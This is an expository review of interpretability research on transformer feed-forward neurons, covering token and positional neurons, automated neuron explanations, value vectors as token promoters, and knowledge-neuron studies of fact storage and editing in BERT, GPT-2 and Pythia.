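Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, also looked beyond the strongest activations. They studied OPT, a family of models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT uses ReLU, so a neuron's activation is either positive or exactly zero. They recorded which neurons were active on each of over five million tokens from encyclopedia articles, forum posts, mathematics and code.

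They defined a token detector as a neuron that, for some group of at most five tokens, is active at least 95% of the time when one of them appears and has at least 95% of its activations on those tokens. A list of top examples can't establish either condition. Even if every top example for a key ends with "press", the neuron may often be inactive when that word occurs, and most of its activations may come from other words.

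The largest OPT model has 5,351 token detectors. Most respond to variants of a single word, such as "weather" with and without a capital letter. One in layer 10 responds to "he", "him" and "himself". Across all layers, the detectors cover more than 10,000 tokens, and each layer covers mostly tokens that the layers below it do not. Voita and colleagues found similar detectors for sequences of two and three tokens.

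These token detectors fit the conjecture about keys almost perfectly, but they are rare. The largest OPT model has about 2.4 million feed-forward neurons, and roughly 0.2% of them are token detectors. Voita and colleagues looked for token detectors only in the lower half of the network, where neurons are active less often. They suggest that simple word patterns are few enough for some to have their own neurons in a large model, while upper layers have to represent far more concepts than they have neurons.

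Many other neurons in the lower half were never active. In some layers of the largest model, more than 70% of neurons stayed at zero on a larger sample of over 20 million tokens. Voita and colleagues call these neurons dead, though some may respond to patterns too rare to appear in the sample. The 350-million-parameter model has no dead neurons. It is also the only one that rescales the vector after each attention and feed-forward step instead of before, so this fairly small design choice may affect how easy the neurons are to interpret.

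Some neurons respond to where a token is rather than what the text says. To find them, Voita and colleagues computed the mutual information between a neuron's activity and the position in the text:

I = (1/T) Σₚ [fₚ log(fₚ/f) + (1 − fₚ) log((1 − fₚ)/(1 − f))]

Here fₚ is the share of texts in which the neuron is active at position p, f is its average over all positions, and T is the number of positions, 2,048. A neuron that is equally active at every position scores zero. The maximum score is log 2, or about 0.69, for a neuron that is always active at half of the positions and never at the other half. Voita and colleagues count a neuron as positional if it scores above 0.05. This threshold misses some clear cases, such as a neuron that is always active at the first ten positions and never elsewhere, which scores only about 0.03.

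In the second layer of the smallest model, ten neurons switch on and off at regular intervals along the text. They are offset from one another, so together they cover every position. Their pattern is the same for encyclopedia articles, mathematics and code. Larger models don't have these alternating neurons, but some of their neurons are active mainly before or after a certain position.

Voita and colleagues conclude that feed-forward layers can work in ways that don't fit the key-value memory view. Positional neurons are counterexamples to the conjecture that every key captures a pattern in the text. They still fit the key-value formula, because the residual stream carries information about position and a key can match that too. But they also seem to contradict the second half of the conjecture, since their values don't appear to favour any meaningful set of next tokens.

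### Explanations written by language models

Token counts can identify a neuron that responds to "weather" but not one that responds to a topic. For topics, researchers have increasingly used language models as annotators. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to explain the neurons of GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) describes the method. GPT-4 first receives the 20 texts, out of 50,000, that activate a neuron most, and writes a short explanation. It then uses the explanation, without seeing the activations, to predict how active the neuron will be on each token of some test texts. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

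Most explanations scored badly. In layer 10, the average score was 0.147 on a mixture of top and random texts, and a correlation of that size accounts for about 2% of the variance. Scores were lower in later layers and in larger models. According to OpenAI's summary of the project, over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons scored at least 0.8, but most of these were not very interesting. GPT-4 also wrote worse explanations than humans, so the low scores partly reflect the limits of GPT-4 rather than the neurons.

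Bills and colleagues also searched for directions in layer 10 that would be easy to explain, by repeatedly adjusting a direction to raise its score. The resulting directions averaged 0.718. They had an advantage over the neurons because only the directions were optimised for the score. Still, the large gap suggests that patterns a person could describe often don't correspond to single neurons.

Even an explanation with a high score can have large errors. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons that by their count scored at least 0.8. They had GPT-3.5 write sentences that fit each explanation, and searched a large corpus for text that activates the neuron. On average, a neuron was active for 64% of the sentences that fit its explanation, and only 50% of the text that activated it fit the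 explanation. For example, a neuron explained as "days of the week" was active on a sentence about Wednesday but not on one about Thursday, and was also active on one about Philadelphia.

The score missed these errors because it used only ten texts per neuron, five with top activations and five random ones. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" and the explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". The explanation will get a perfect score unless one of the five random texts contains "2001", which is very unlikely. Huang and colleagues avoided this problem by testing many instances of each explanation.

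These tests show only that a neuron's activity correlates with a pattern, so Huang and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the neurons. They gave GPT-2 XL a prompt such as "The year after 2023 is", set certain neurons to the values they have for "The year after 2000 is", and checked whether the answer changed to 2001. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their GPT-4 explanations had about as much effect as neurons chosen at random. Neurons chosen because their activity closely tracked the relevant words had far more effect, but hundreds of them had to be changed. Changing a single neuron did not change the answer in any task.

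The neurons may still detect patterns. If hundreds of neurons carry the same information, changing one will make little difference even if each is a good detector. An accurate description of what activates a neuron may therefore not help to predict what the model will do.

More recent methods allow for several patterns per neuron. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) have GPT-4o describe what activates a neuron, split the description into separate conditions and group similar ones. GPT-4o then rewrites each group's description up to five times, using a score as feedback. They applied this method to the 200 most frequently active neurons in each of four layers of three models.

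| Model | Groups per neuron | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.5 to 5.5 | 0.39 to 0.52 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.2 to 2.5 | 0.55 to 0.66 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.3 to 2.4 | 0.56 to 0.59 |

The ranges are for averages across layers. The scores are also correlations, but they aren't directly comparable with those for GPT-2 XL because each explanation has to predict only part of a neuron's behaviour.

The number of groups probably overstates how many unrelated things activate a neuron. For one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B, an older method gave a single explanation, that it responds to certain American cities, such as Corvallis and Auburn. NeuronScope gave three: the word "Rolla", towns with notable institutions, and any populated place in the world. Rolla is a town in Missouri, so the third explanation includes the other two. The most frequently active neurons may also respond to more things than other neurons.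 All three models have gated layers, in which a neuron's activity depends on two dot products, so the results concern whole neurons rather than single first-layer rows.

Some neurons have clearly unrelated triggers. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) examines neurons that contribute to grammatical agreement, comparing automated descriptions with the texts that activate each neuron most. One neuron in layer 17 responds to plural nouns in several languages, which fits the conjecture well. Another, in layer 30, activates most positively on the English word "it" and most negatively on various Russian nouns and pronouns. A ReLU neuron could not respond in both directions, because its activation is never negative.

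Researchers can also test a description on text written for the purpose. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) derives descriptions from a neuron's weights and has a language model write 40 sentences that should activate the neuron and 40 that shouldn't. This tests whether the described pattern activates the neuron, which top examples can't do. However, the language model is told to make the second set completely unrelated to the description, so a neuron described as responding to Wednesdays could pass even if it responded to every day of the week.

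### Speech and code

If feed-forward keys detect patterns in general, they should also do so in models trained on other kinds of data. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Property Neurons in Self-Supervised Speech Transformers*, mainly on MelHuBERT, a model trained on speech recordings. They used recordings in which each short frame was labelled with its speech sound, and noted which neurons were among the most active 1% in each frame, rather than looking at top examples. A neuron counts as active for a sound if it is in the top 1% more often than expected by chance, that is, in more than 1% of the sound's frames. This threshold is low, but a neuron must also pass it for at least 80% of the sounds in a group, such as sounds made by female speakers, and must not do the same for a competing group.

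Lin and colleagues checked whether these neurons matter by setting the value vectors of one group's neurons to zero in a version of the model trained to recognise speakers.

| Neurons erased | Rise in error rate for male speakers | Rise in error rate for female speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Male group | 22.4 points | 2.2 points |
| Female group | 4.1 points | 18.6 points |

The neurons evidently carry information that the model needs much more for one group than for the other. This is better causal evidence than Geva and colleagues had for their keys, but it concerns sets of neurons rather than individual ones. It also doesn't show that the pattern is gender itself, because many of the neurons Lin and colleagues found for gender were also ones they found for pitch, and gender and pitch are strongly correlated in speech.

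In *Looking into Black Box Code Language Models*, Haider, Farooq and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment of Geva and colleagues more closely. They used two code-writing models, CodeGen-Mono and PolyCoder, each with 32 layers and 327,680 keys, and collected the top 50 examples for every key from 5,000 files each of Python, Go and Java. As in the Wikipedia model, keys in the lowest layers mostly responded to particular words, such as "frame" or "runtime", and higher keys to broader topics. One key in layer 26 of CodeGen-Mono had top examples about colour conversion, image resolution and checking whether an object is an image. However, a key in layer 8 of PolyCoder already responded to several ways of reporting errors in Java, so the boundary between lower and higher layers was not sharp.

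Haider and colleagues couldn't read the examples for every key, so they searched them for chosen terms, such as calls to the Python library NumPy, and read a selection of the matching keys. This shows that keys for such topics exist, but not how common they are. Judging what counts as one pattern was also difficult. They present a key in layer 18 as responding to unrelated things, citing examples that involve labels, Euler angles and a data buffer. But all three lines convert data into an array, so another reader might have called this a single pattern.

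Haider and colleagues then set the keys related to a library to zero and found that the model became much worse at completing calls to that library, with little effect on other code. They conclude that the model's knowledge of a library is highly localised. But they count a key as related if the library appears among its top examples, and 114,020 keys, or 35% of the total, have at least one top-50 example that mentions NumPy. If they masked all of these, the experiment shows that the keys matter for NumPy, but not that the model stores its knowledge of NumPy in a small number of places.

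## What the second-layer columns write and how they add up

The second half of the conjecture is that each value represents the tokens that tend to follow its key's pattern. Geva and colleagues tested this in the same 16-layer Wikipedia model by comparing each value with the text that most activates its key. The two matched for a small minority of neurons, nearly all in the upper layers. They also found that the sum of a layer's values usually favours a token that is not the top token of any single value.

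### From a value vector to a ranking of tokens

A value vector has the same length as the residual stream, so one can multiply it by the unembedding as if it were the model's final vector. Each token w then gets a score v · e_w, where e_w is the unembedding's vector for that token, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. These probabilities depend on the length of the vector, which the coefficient changes whenever the layer runs. The order of the tokens is the same for every positive coefficient, so the ranking is safer to interpret. (Gated layers can have negative coefficients, which reverse the order.)

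Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, write out what a value does to the prediction. If the residual stream is x and a neuron adds mv to it, then, leaving out rescaling,

p(w | x + mv) ∝ exp(e_w · x) × exp(m e_w · v)

The neuron therefore multiplies each token's probability by a factor, and the softmax then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. With a coefficient of 0.5, a token that scores 2 gets a factor of about 2.7, and a token that scores −2 gets about 0.37. A token that scores zero gets a factor of 1, but it still loses probability if others gain.

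This calculation assumes that every layer represents tokens in the same way as the final layer, an assumption Geva and colleagues call naive. A value in layer 3 passes through 13 more blocks before it reaches the unembedding, and those blocks may use it in some other way. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) shows that the statistics of the residual stream drift from layer to layer and often change sharply at the final layer. A learned linear map for each layer corrects much of this and gives far better predictions from the earlier layers. Without such a map, the top tokens in early layers are mostly rare ones, according to *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025), probably because most of the vocabulary is rare. A meaningless top token for a value in a low layer may therefore be a result of the method.

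### Does the value match what follows the pattern?

For every neuron, Geva and colleagues took the prefix that gave it the highest coefficient and checked whether the next word in the training text was the value's top token. The agreement rate was close to zero in layers 1 to 10, then rose quickly from layer 11 to about 3.5%. A word drawn at random from the vocabulary of 267,744 would match only 0.0004% of the time. The rate in the upper layers is therefore nearly 9,000 times chance, but it still amounts to only about 143 of the 4,096 neurons in a layer.

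The rate is low partly because the test is very strict. For example, many different times could follow the top prefixes of the time-range key in layer 13, and a value that made all of them likely would fail the test unless the time it ranked highest was the correct one. Each key also tends to have several patterns but has only one value. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* describes this asymmetry in two gated models, where different inputs match different parts of a neuron's input weights, but the neuron writes all the concepts in its output vector at once whenever it is active.

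The comparison with chance is less impressive than it looks, because some words are much more common than others. "The" makes up around 5% of English text, so if every value had "the" as its top token, the agreement rate might well be about as high, even with no link between particular keys and values. A better baseline would compare each value with the texts that activate other keys in the same layer, much like the random re-pairings that Oh and colleagues used. The same problem affects the finding that the next word tends to rank higher in the value's list in later layers.

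Geva and colleagues also looked at the 100 values that give their top token the highest probability, 97 of which are in layers 11 to 16. For each value, they checked the 50 prefixes that most activate its key. For 46 of the 100 values, the top token followed at least one of these prefixes.

| Layer | Value's top token | Share of the 50 prefixes it follows | End of one such prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
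| 15 | part | 92% | "owing in large" |
| 16 | line | 84% | "with one ship of the" |
| 15 | each | 68% | "when bees and wasps resemble" |
| 16 | played | 16% | "a depressed man (" |
| 13 | extratropical | 4% | "large scale storms such as" |
| 12 | jail | 4% | "sentenced to twenty days in" |

The first two neurons behave as the conjecture predicts, completing set phrases such as "in large part" and "ship of the line". But one match in 50 is a weak requirement, and "jail" meets it with only two. The other 54 values had no match, although the probabilities they gave their top tokens were among the highest in the model.

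Agreement may be near zero in the lower layers because their values favour suitable next tokens in a form that the unembedding can't decode, or because they supply something else, such as information for later layers. At least some lower-layer values do favour plausible next tokens. In the largest OPT model, Voita and colleagues found a neuron in layer 5 that detects the word "weather", and the top tokens of its value include "patterns" and "conditions".

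### Values as promoters of concepts

Geva, Caciularu and colleagues asked the looser question of whether a value's top tokens have anything in common, regardless of what activates the key. For 160 values from the Wikipedia model and 120 from GPT-2, annotators looked for concepts shared by at least four of the top 30 tokens. The comparison included random vectors with the same mean and spread as the real values, a control that the study of keys had lacked. The annotators also examined the outputs of whole layers.

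| Vectors | Top tokens that fit a concept, Wikipedia model | Top tokens that fit a concept, GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Single values | 55.1% | 36.7% |
| Random vectors | 22.7% | 16% |
| Whole layer outputs | 19.7% | 11.8% |

The figures for values and layer outputs leave out concepts made up only of punctuation or very common words. One value in GPT-2 has "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda" among its top tokens, and another has "which", "whose" and "whom". Concepts like these appeared in every layer. In the Wikipedia model, the only patterns in the random vectors were names, which make up much of its vocabulary.

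The values also affect what the model writes. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues picked ten values in GPT-2 that promote words such as "safe" and "thank", and fixed their coefficients at 3. On prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, the share of toxic completions fell from 58.5% to 30.8%, though perplexity rose from 21.7 to 25.3.

Many values have no readable concept, even when their neurons respond to something specific. *Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) searched several gated models for neurons whose activations best distinguish correct from incorrect answers. The top tokens of these neurons' values had no visible connection to truth. In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, Oskin (2026) designed a transformer to be easy to interpret. Most of its feed-forward units were selective about their inputs, but only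 about half wrote something that fit a category of words, even with a learned map for each layer.

### Adding up the values in a layer

To study how values combine, Geva and colleagues ran 4,000 prefixes from outside the training set through the Wikipedia model. The share of active neurons, typically 10% to 50%, was lowest around layer 10. They compared the top token of each layer's output with the top tokens of all 4,096 values in that layer. In every layer, the output's top token differed from every value's top token for at least about 68% of prefixes.

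A sum can easily favour a token that none of its parts puts first. Suppose that three values, each with a coefficient of 1, give these scores to four tokens:

| | Paris | Rome | London | Madrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value A | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Value B | −1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| A + B | 2 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Value C | 0 | −3 | 0 | 1 |
| A + B + C | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

A's top token is Paris and B's is London, but the top token of their sum is Rome, which ranks second in both. Adding C makes London the top token. Someone who looked only at C's top token would conclude that C promotes Madrid, but its main effect is to lower Rome.

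The remaining cases, up to 32% in a layer, don't all show a single neuron supplying the answer. A + B + C would count as a match because London is B's top token, but Rome would have won without C. The comparison also covers every value in the layer, even those of inactive neurons. In 60% of the matches, the token was a very common word such as "the" or "of", and in 43% the prefix had fewer than five tokens. Geva and colleagues suggest that single neurons may hold very common patterns, so the layer doesn't need to combine values to produce them.

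The results for whole layer outputs are consistent with this. In the Wikipedia model, over half of a typical value's top tokens fit a concept, but the share falls to 19.7% when the values are added up, no higher than for random vectors. Counting punctuation and very common words raises the share to 39.4%, still lower than for single values. In GPT-2, however, it rises to 46%, higher than for single values.

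Current models also seem to need many neurons at once. Their activations are almost never exactly zero, so counting active neurons no longer works. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues, 2025) instead sets the smallest activations to zero for each input and measures what share can be removed while keeping 99% of the model's accuracy. The average was about 68% in LLaDA-8B, which generates text by filling in masked words, and lower in ordinary Llama models. In LLaDA-8B, the remaining third is still thousands of neurons per layer, though a better way of choosing which to drop might leave fewer.

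### Changing the running prediction

Each feed-forward layer adds its output to a residual stream whose top token is often already the model's final prediction. This was true in about a third of cases in the bottom few layers, and the share grew rapidly from layer 10. Adding a layer's output usually left the residual stream's top token unchanged, even though the layer's own top token was usually different. When the top token did change, it rarely became the layer's top token. More often it became a compromise, a token that had ranked first in neither the residual stream nor the layer's output.

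The table above contains such a compromise. If A + B is the residual stream and C is the layer's output, Rome scores highest in the stream, Madrid in the layer's output, and London in their sum. Geva and colleagues conjectured that feed-forward layers may work partly by "veto", lowering the top token's score so that another candidate takes its place. They examined 100 cases where the last layer changed the top token to a compromise. The new word was related to the old one in 34 cases, as when "gastric" became "stomach", and unrelated in the other 66, as when "people" became "same".

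The follow-up study found little support for the veto. Each time a token lost first place, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues computed the scores it received from the ten values with the largest contributions. In a 24-layer version of GPT-2, the average score was only 0.1, compared with 1.3 for tokens that rose to first place and stayed there. The 1.3 is unsurprising, since a token needs a push to rise, but the 0.1 suggests that leading tokens mostly lose because others overtake them. However, the 0.1 is an average of opposing effects. The ten values included one that lowered the losing token's score by 3.6 and one that raised it by 4.0, on average. In the last few layers, some of the largest contributions pushed strongly against the leading token.

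*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) gives suppression a larger role. It classifies neurons by how their values affect token scores. Prediction neurons raise the scores of a set of related tokens, such as the years from 1700 to 2050, and suppression neurons lower the scores of such a set. Prediction neurons become more common from about the middle of the network, but suppression neurons are more common at the very end. The pattern is much the same in the Pythia models. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) reports both types in the last layers of OLMo-7B, a gated model.

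Oddly, the neurons that suppress years are more active when the next token really is a year. The study's explanation is that many neurons make separate, imperfect estimates of whether a year comes next, and that adding positive and negative contributions gives a more reliable answer than any one of them. (Other late neurons adjust the model's confidence without favouring particular tokens.)

In the lower layers, suppression also helps to clear the current token out of the residual stream, which must eventually predict the next one. Voita and colleagues found that over 80% of token detectors in OPT have values that point away from the tokens they detect. The "weather" neuron, for instance, promotes "patterns" and suppresses "weather". A list of the value's top tokens would not show this suppression.

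### Why this is not like retrieving a record

A feed-forward layer returns a sum in which the effect of each value depends on all the others, unlike a database, where a query selects a record and the result doesn't depend on the other records. In the example, A and B together produce Rome, though no value has Rome as its content. A third value can remove Rome without containing a better answer.

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, found the same kind of addition across a whole model when it recalls a fact. They gave Pythia-2.8B prompts such as "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of" and measured how much each component directly raised the score of each possible answer. At the last token, the feed-forward layers raised the scores of many sports, whichever athlete the prompt named, and did not favour the correct one. Some attention heads also raised sports in general, while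 others raised facts about the athlete, including ones that didn't answer the question. Basketball had the highest total because components of both kinds raised it. The feed-forward layers may still supply facts about Bryant earlier, at the tokens of his name, for attention to carry forward.

Only a small share of the active neurons may matter for a particular behaviour. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports that about 100 feed-forward neurons are enough to control whether a model makes verbs agree with their subjects. That is few for a language model, but the control is still spread across about a hundred neurons rather than stored in one entry, which fits the per-layer reading better than the per-neuron one.

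## Do single neurons store single facts?

An isolated fact, such as Dublin being the capital of Ireland, is a better candidate for storage in a single neuron than verb agreement, which affects almost every sentence and so might well use many neurons. In the strongest version of the per-neuron reading, one neuron's key matches text where the name of Ireland's capital should come next, and its value raises the score of "Dublin". Switching off that neuron should remove the fact without affecting others. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) came close to this claim in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*. They reported that about four "knowledge neurons" express a typical fact in BERT. Later studies have found neurons with large effects on factual answers, but little evidence that any of them holds just one fact.

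### Finding knowledge neurons in BERT

BERT predicts missing words, so Dai and colleagues tested its knowledge with prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is ___". They used 27,738 facts about 34 relations, such as capital or place of birth, with an average of 8.6 phrasings per relation. Their version of BERT has 12 layers with 3,072 neurons each.

They scored each neuron with a method called integrated gradients. Let m be the neuron's normal coefficient at the blank, and let P(z) be the probability of the correct answer when one sets that coefficient to z. The score is

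Attr = m ∫₀¹ P′(αm) dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the coefficient rises from zero to its normal value, and the integral adds up the resulting changes in probability. In this form, the score is P(m) − P(0). If "Dublin" has a probability of 0.6 normally and 0.5 with the neuron switched off, the neuron's score is 0.1.

A neuron could score highly because it responds to the wording of a prompt rather than to the fact. To filter out such neurons, Dai and colleagues first kept the neurons that scored more than 20% of the highest score for each prompt, then kept only those shared by more than 70% of a fact's phrasings. They adjusted the 70% threshold until the facts in a relation had between two and five neurons on average. The final average of 4.13 neurons per fact is therefore largely a result of this adjustment and doesn't measure how many neurons a fact needs.

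For comparison, they put the neurons with the highest activations through the same filter.

| | Knowledge neurons | Neurons chosen by activation |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons in common, two facts with the same relation | 1.23 | 2.85 |
| Neurons in common, two facts with different relations | 0.09 | 1.92 |
| Change in the answer's probability with coefficients at zero | −29.0% | −1.5% |
| Change in the answer's probability with coefficients doubled | +31.2% | −1.3% |

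The probability was almost certain to fall, because the neurons were chosen for their high scores, and the score already measures how much the probability falls when a neuron is switched off. The size of the fall, 29%, is more informative. With its knowledge neurons set to zero, BERT still gave the correct answer about 71% of its original probability, so much of what it needs for the answer must be available outside those neurons.

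Dai and colleagues also tested the knowledge neurons on new texts from the web. The neurons' average activation was 0.485 on texts that contained both the subject and the answer, with the answer masked, and 0.019 on texts that contained only the subject. But in the subject-only texts they masked random words, so a neuron that responds whenever a city's name is missing would also show this gap. In one example, the neurons for Ireland's capital were far more active on a sentence calling Dublin the capital than on one that merely mentioned Dublin and Ireland, but a neuron for capitals in general would show the same difference.

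### Editing a fact through its neurons

If a neuron's value holds a fact, changing the value should change the fact. Dai and colleagues subtracted the old answer's embedding t from the values of a fact's neurons and added eight times the new answer's embedding t′:

vᵢ → vᵢ − t + 8t′

The new answer became BERT's top prediction in 34.4% of cases, while changing the same number of random neurons never had this effect. This doesn't show that the neurons held the old fact, because a large copy of the new answer in any neuron's value will promote that answer whenever the neuron is active. Many of the random neurons may have been inactive on the prompt, so random neurons that were active would have been a fairer comparison.

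"Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" reports clearer results for whole relations than for single facts. Setting the values of the 20 neurons identified most often for "place of birth" to zero raised perplexity by 107% on prompts about birthplaces and by 1% on other prompts. Some neurons evidently matter much more for one relation than for others, but a neuron that helps the model recall birthplaces in general does not store a particular person's birthplace.

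Meng and colleagues tested neuron-level editing on GPT-2 XL using CounterFact, a benchmark of false statements that an edited model should adopt. The first two columns below give the share of cases in which the model assigned a higher probability to the new answer than to the true one. The third gives the share in which it still assigned a higher probability to the correct answer for similar subjects, and the overall score is the harmonic mean of all three.

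| | Original prompt | Paraphrases | Similar subjects | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 30.5 |
| Edited through knowledge neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 | 35.6 |

The unedited model scores above zero because it already preferred some of the false answers. Neuron-level editing barely improved on that score, while rank-one editing, which changes the whole second matrix of a layer, scored 89.2. Neuron-level editing may have done worse here because Dai and colleagues developed it for BERT, a different kind of model. In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) cite success rates from other tests between 1.7% and 47.9%, depending on the model and the dataset, and consider them too low to support the idea that the neurons store facts.

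### The same search finds grammar

Niu and colleagues also applied the search for knowledge neurons to grammar, to check whether it finds anything specific to facts. In one test, BERT had to choose between "those" and "that" in "Carl cures ___ horses". They put each of 283 determiner-noun pairs into 1,000 sentences, which they used in place of the paraphrases.

One neuron passed the filter for every combination with "these" or "those" and for none with "this" or "that". Another passed for most of the singular combinations. Switching off the plural neuron also made BERT less likely to use plural words that weren't part of the search, such as "two" and "several". It had the same effect on "scattered", which usually goes with plurals but can describe a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting". Niu and colleagues take this as a sign that the neuron tracks which words tend to occur together rather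 than a rule of grammar. Switching off the neuron rarely changed which determiner BERT preferred, since it still preferred the correct one in 94.8% of cases, down from 100%.

Niu and colleagues conclude that feed-forward layers store patterns of word use rather than knowledge. The experiment doesn't establish this, because a layer could store both, and the key-value conjecture predicts that some neurons would respond to plurals. The experiment does show that finding a few neurons for a fact isn't evidence that they store it. The same search found equally consistent neurons for grammar in the same upper layers, and Niu and colleagues adjusted the threshold in the same way to end up with two to five of them.

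They also argue that if a model has learned a fact, its output should be consistent with what the fact implies. After GPT-2 XL was edited to say that Canada's capital is Rome, it still wrote that Ottawa was Canada's capital when the sentence began with "Ottawa". After another edit, it recommended a lawyer for a toothache but a dentist for tooth pain. These results are a reason to be cautious about treating edits as evidence of stored knowledge. Both were rank-one edits, so they don't test knowledge neurons directly.

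The search can also pick out neurons that have little to do with the prompt. *Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) scored the neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 Small on 20 factual prompts. Eight neurons were among the top 20 for at least 16 of the prompts, though the answers ranged from "Paris" to "Jupiter". Setting the top 20 neurons to zero raised the probability of the correct answer by 8 percentage points on average. Balogh infers that these neurons push the model towards common words such as "the", and that removing them lets information from attention through. The rise is unexpected because, by the formula, switching off a single neuron with a positive score should lower the probability, but the effects of 20 neurons need not add up when they are removed together. The result covers one layer of a small model, and Balogh leaves open whether it also applies to BERT.

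### How Pythia looks up an athlete's sport

In 2023, a team led by Neel Nanda at Google DeepMind tried to work out, neuron by neuron, how Pythia-2.8B recalls which sport an athlete plays. They gave the model prompts such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" and studied 1,500 baseball, basketball and American football players whose sport it named correctly.

A single name is usually not enough to identify an athlete, so the model has to combine the tokens. Google DeepMind found that it does so in three steps, counting layers from zero:

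1. Attention in layers 0 and 1 copies information about the first name to the position of the surname. For names of two tokens, the result is roughly a sum of one vector for the first name and one for the surname.
2. Feed-forward layers 2 to 6 turn this sum into a vector from which a linear classifier can read the sport.
3. Attention heads in later layers, mainly one in layer 16, carry the sport to the end of the prompt and raise its score.

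A version of the network with only the summed names, the five feed-forward layers and a linear classifier still gave the right sport for 86% of the athletes. The lookup therefore happens in those five layers, and the remaining question was which neurons do it.

Their simplest hypothesis was that individual neurons recognise combinations of names in one step. For example, the neuron

ReLU(is_Michael + is_Jordan − 1)

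has a coefficient of 1 if both names are present and 0 otherwise. A separate neuron for every athlete would be wasteful, so the hypothesis allowed each neuron to recognise several athletes and each athlete to activate several neurons. Every such neuron would work directly from the names and supply all the facts about an athlete. Google DeepMind tested three consequences:

- The five layers should work independently, since none would need the results of another. But blocking the connections between them made the model clearly worse, especially those from layer 2.
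- The same neurons should matter for every fact about a person. The team took nine facts about Michael Jordan and replaced each neuron's coefficient with its average, one neuron at a time. The effects on different facts were almost uncorrelated. The exception was a moderate correlation between the year the NBA drafted him and the year of an Olympics, perhaps because both answers are years.
- The nonlinearity of each neuron should do the combining. The team measured how much more strongly a neuron responds to "Michael Jordan" than its responses to the separate names would predict. In a typical neuron that directly affects the answer, its own nonlinearity accounted for only about 23% of this excess. Earlier layers had already done most of the combining.

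The team could not trace the lookup to particular neurons, or even to a single layer, although the second result alone would be consistent with a separate neuron for each fact.

They then considered a two-stage process, in which early layers give each full name its own nearly unrelated vector, like a hash, and later layers map these vectors to sports. To see why the first stage might be needed, suppose a basketball neuron adds a number a for the first name to a number b for the surname and is active when the total exceeds a threshold θ. To recognise both Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan, it needs

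a(Michael) + b(Jordan) > θ and a(Tim) + b(Duncan) > θ

Adding these inequalities and regrouping the terms gives

[a(Michael) + b(Duncan)] + [a(Tim) + b(Jordan)] > 2θ

At least one of the brackets must exceed θ, so the neuron will also be active for "Michael Duncan" or "Tim Jordan". Giving each full name its own vector removes this problem.

The evidence for two stages was mixed. Early layers did make the representation of a name less like a sum of its parts. But a classifier could partly read the sport from those layers, and its accuracy rose fairly smoothly. Under pure hashing, its accuracy should have stayed at chance until the lookup began. The layers also produced larger outputs for known names than for unknown ones. A looser version of the hypothesis could still be true, but the team found it very hard to test.

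One neuron, in layer 5, did have an understandable role. It is more active for a random baseball player than for a random other athlete 89% of the time. Replacing its coefficient with the average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. Part of its role is to amplify a baseball signal that is already present. It also responds to unrelated text, such as "External" in "External Links". The neuron contributes to facts about hundreds of athletes but does not store any athlete's sport by itself.

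The team thinks it mostly failed to explain the lookup. This may be partly because no rule connects names with sports. When a model calculates an answer, it has to produce intermediate results that researchers can look for. If it has memorised a list instead, it can use any combination of neurons that gives the right outputs, and the steps in between need not mean anything. The study also had only 1,500 facts to explain about 50,000 neurons, most of which presumably serve other purposes too.

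### Knowledge neurons in recent models

The best recent evidence for specialised neurons concerns people and places rather than single facts. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons that respond consistently to one of 200 well-known names. They measured activations at the last token of a name in prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump", and standardised them against activations on general prompts. They scored each neuron by the square of its mean divided by its standard deviation, which favours strong and steady responses. They call the highest-scoring neuron for each name an entity cell.

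In Qwen2.5-7B, multiplying the Obama cell's coefficient by −3 reduced normalised recall about Obama from 1.0 to 0.12, while recall about Trump stayed at 0.996. Across all names, 131 of the 200 cells passed a test of this kind. Multiplying by −3 is a harsher test than switching a neuron off, because the neuron then subtracts three times what it would normally add.

Yona and colleagues also replaced the name in a question with "X", gave X the average vector for all the names, and activated one name's cell. On questions that the model could answer with the name present, a correct answer was among the top five predictions 63% of the time, compared with 2% when they activated another name's cell. They chose the activation strength separately for each name, from 1 to 200 times the usual difference from the average, which probably inflated the result. The effect was also much weaker in other model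 families.

| Model | Cells that passed the suppression test, out of 200 | Names for which activation restored knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
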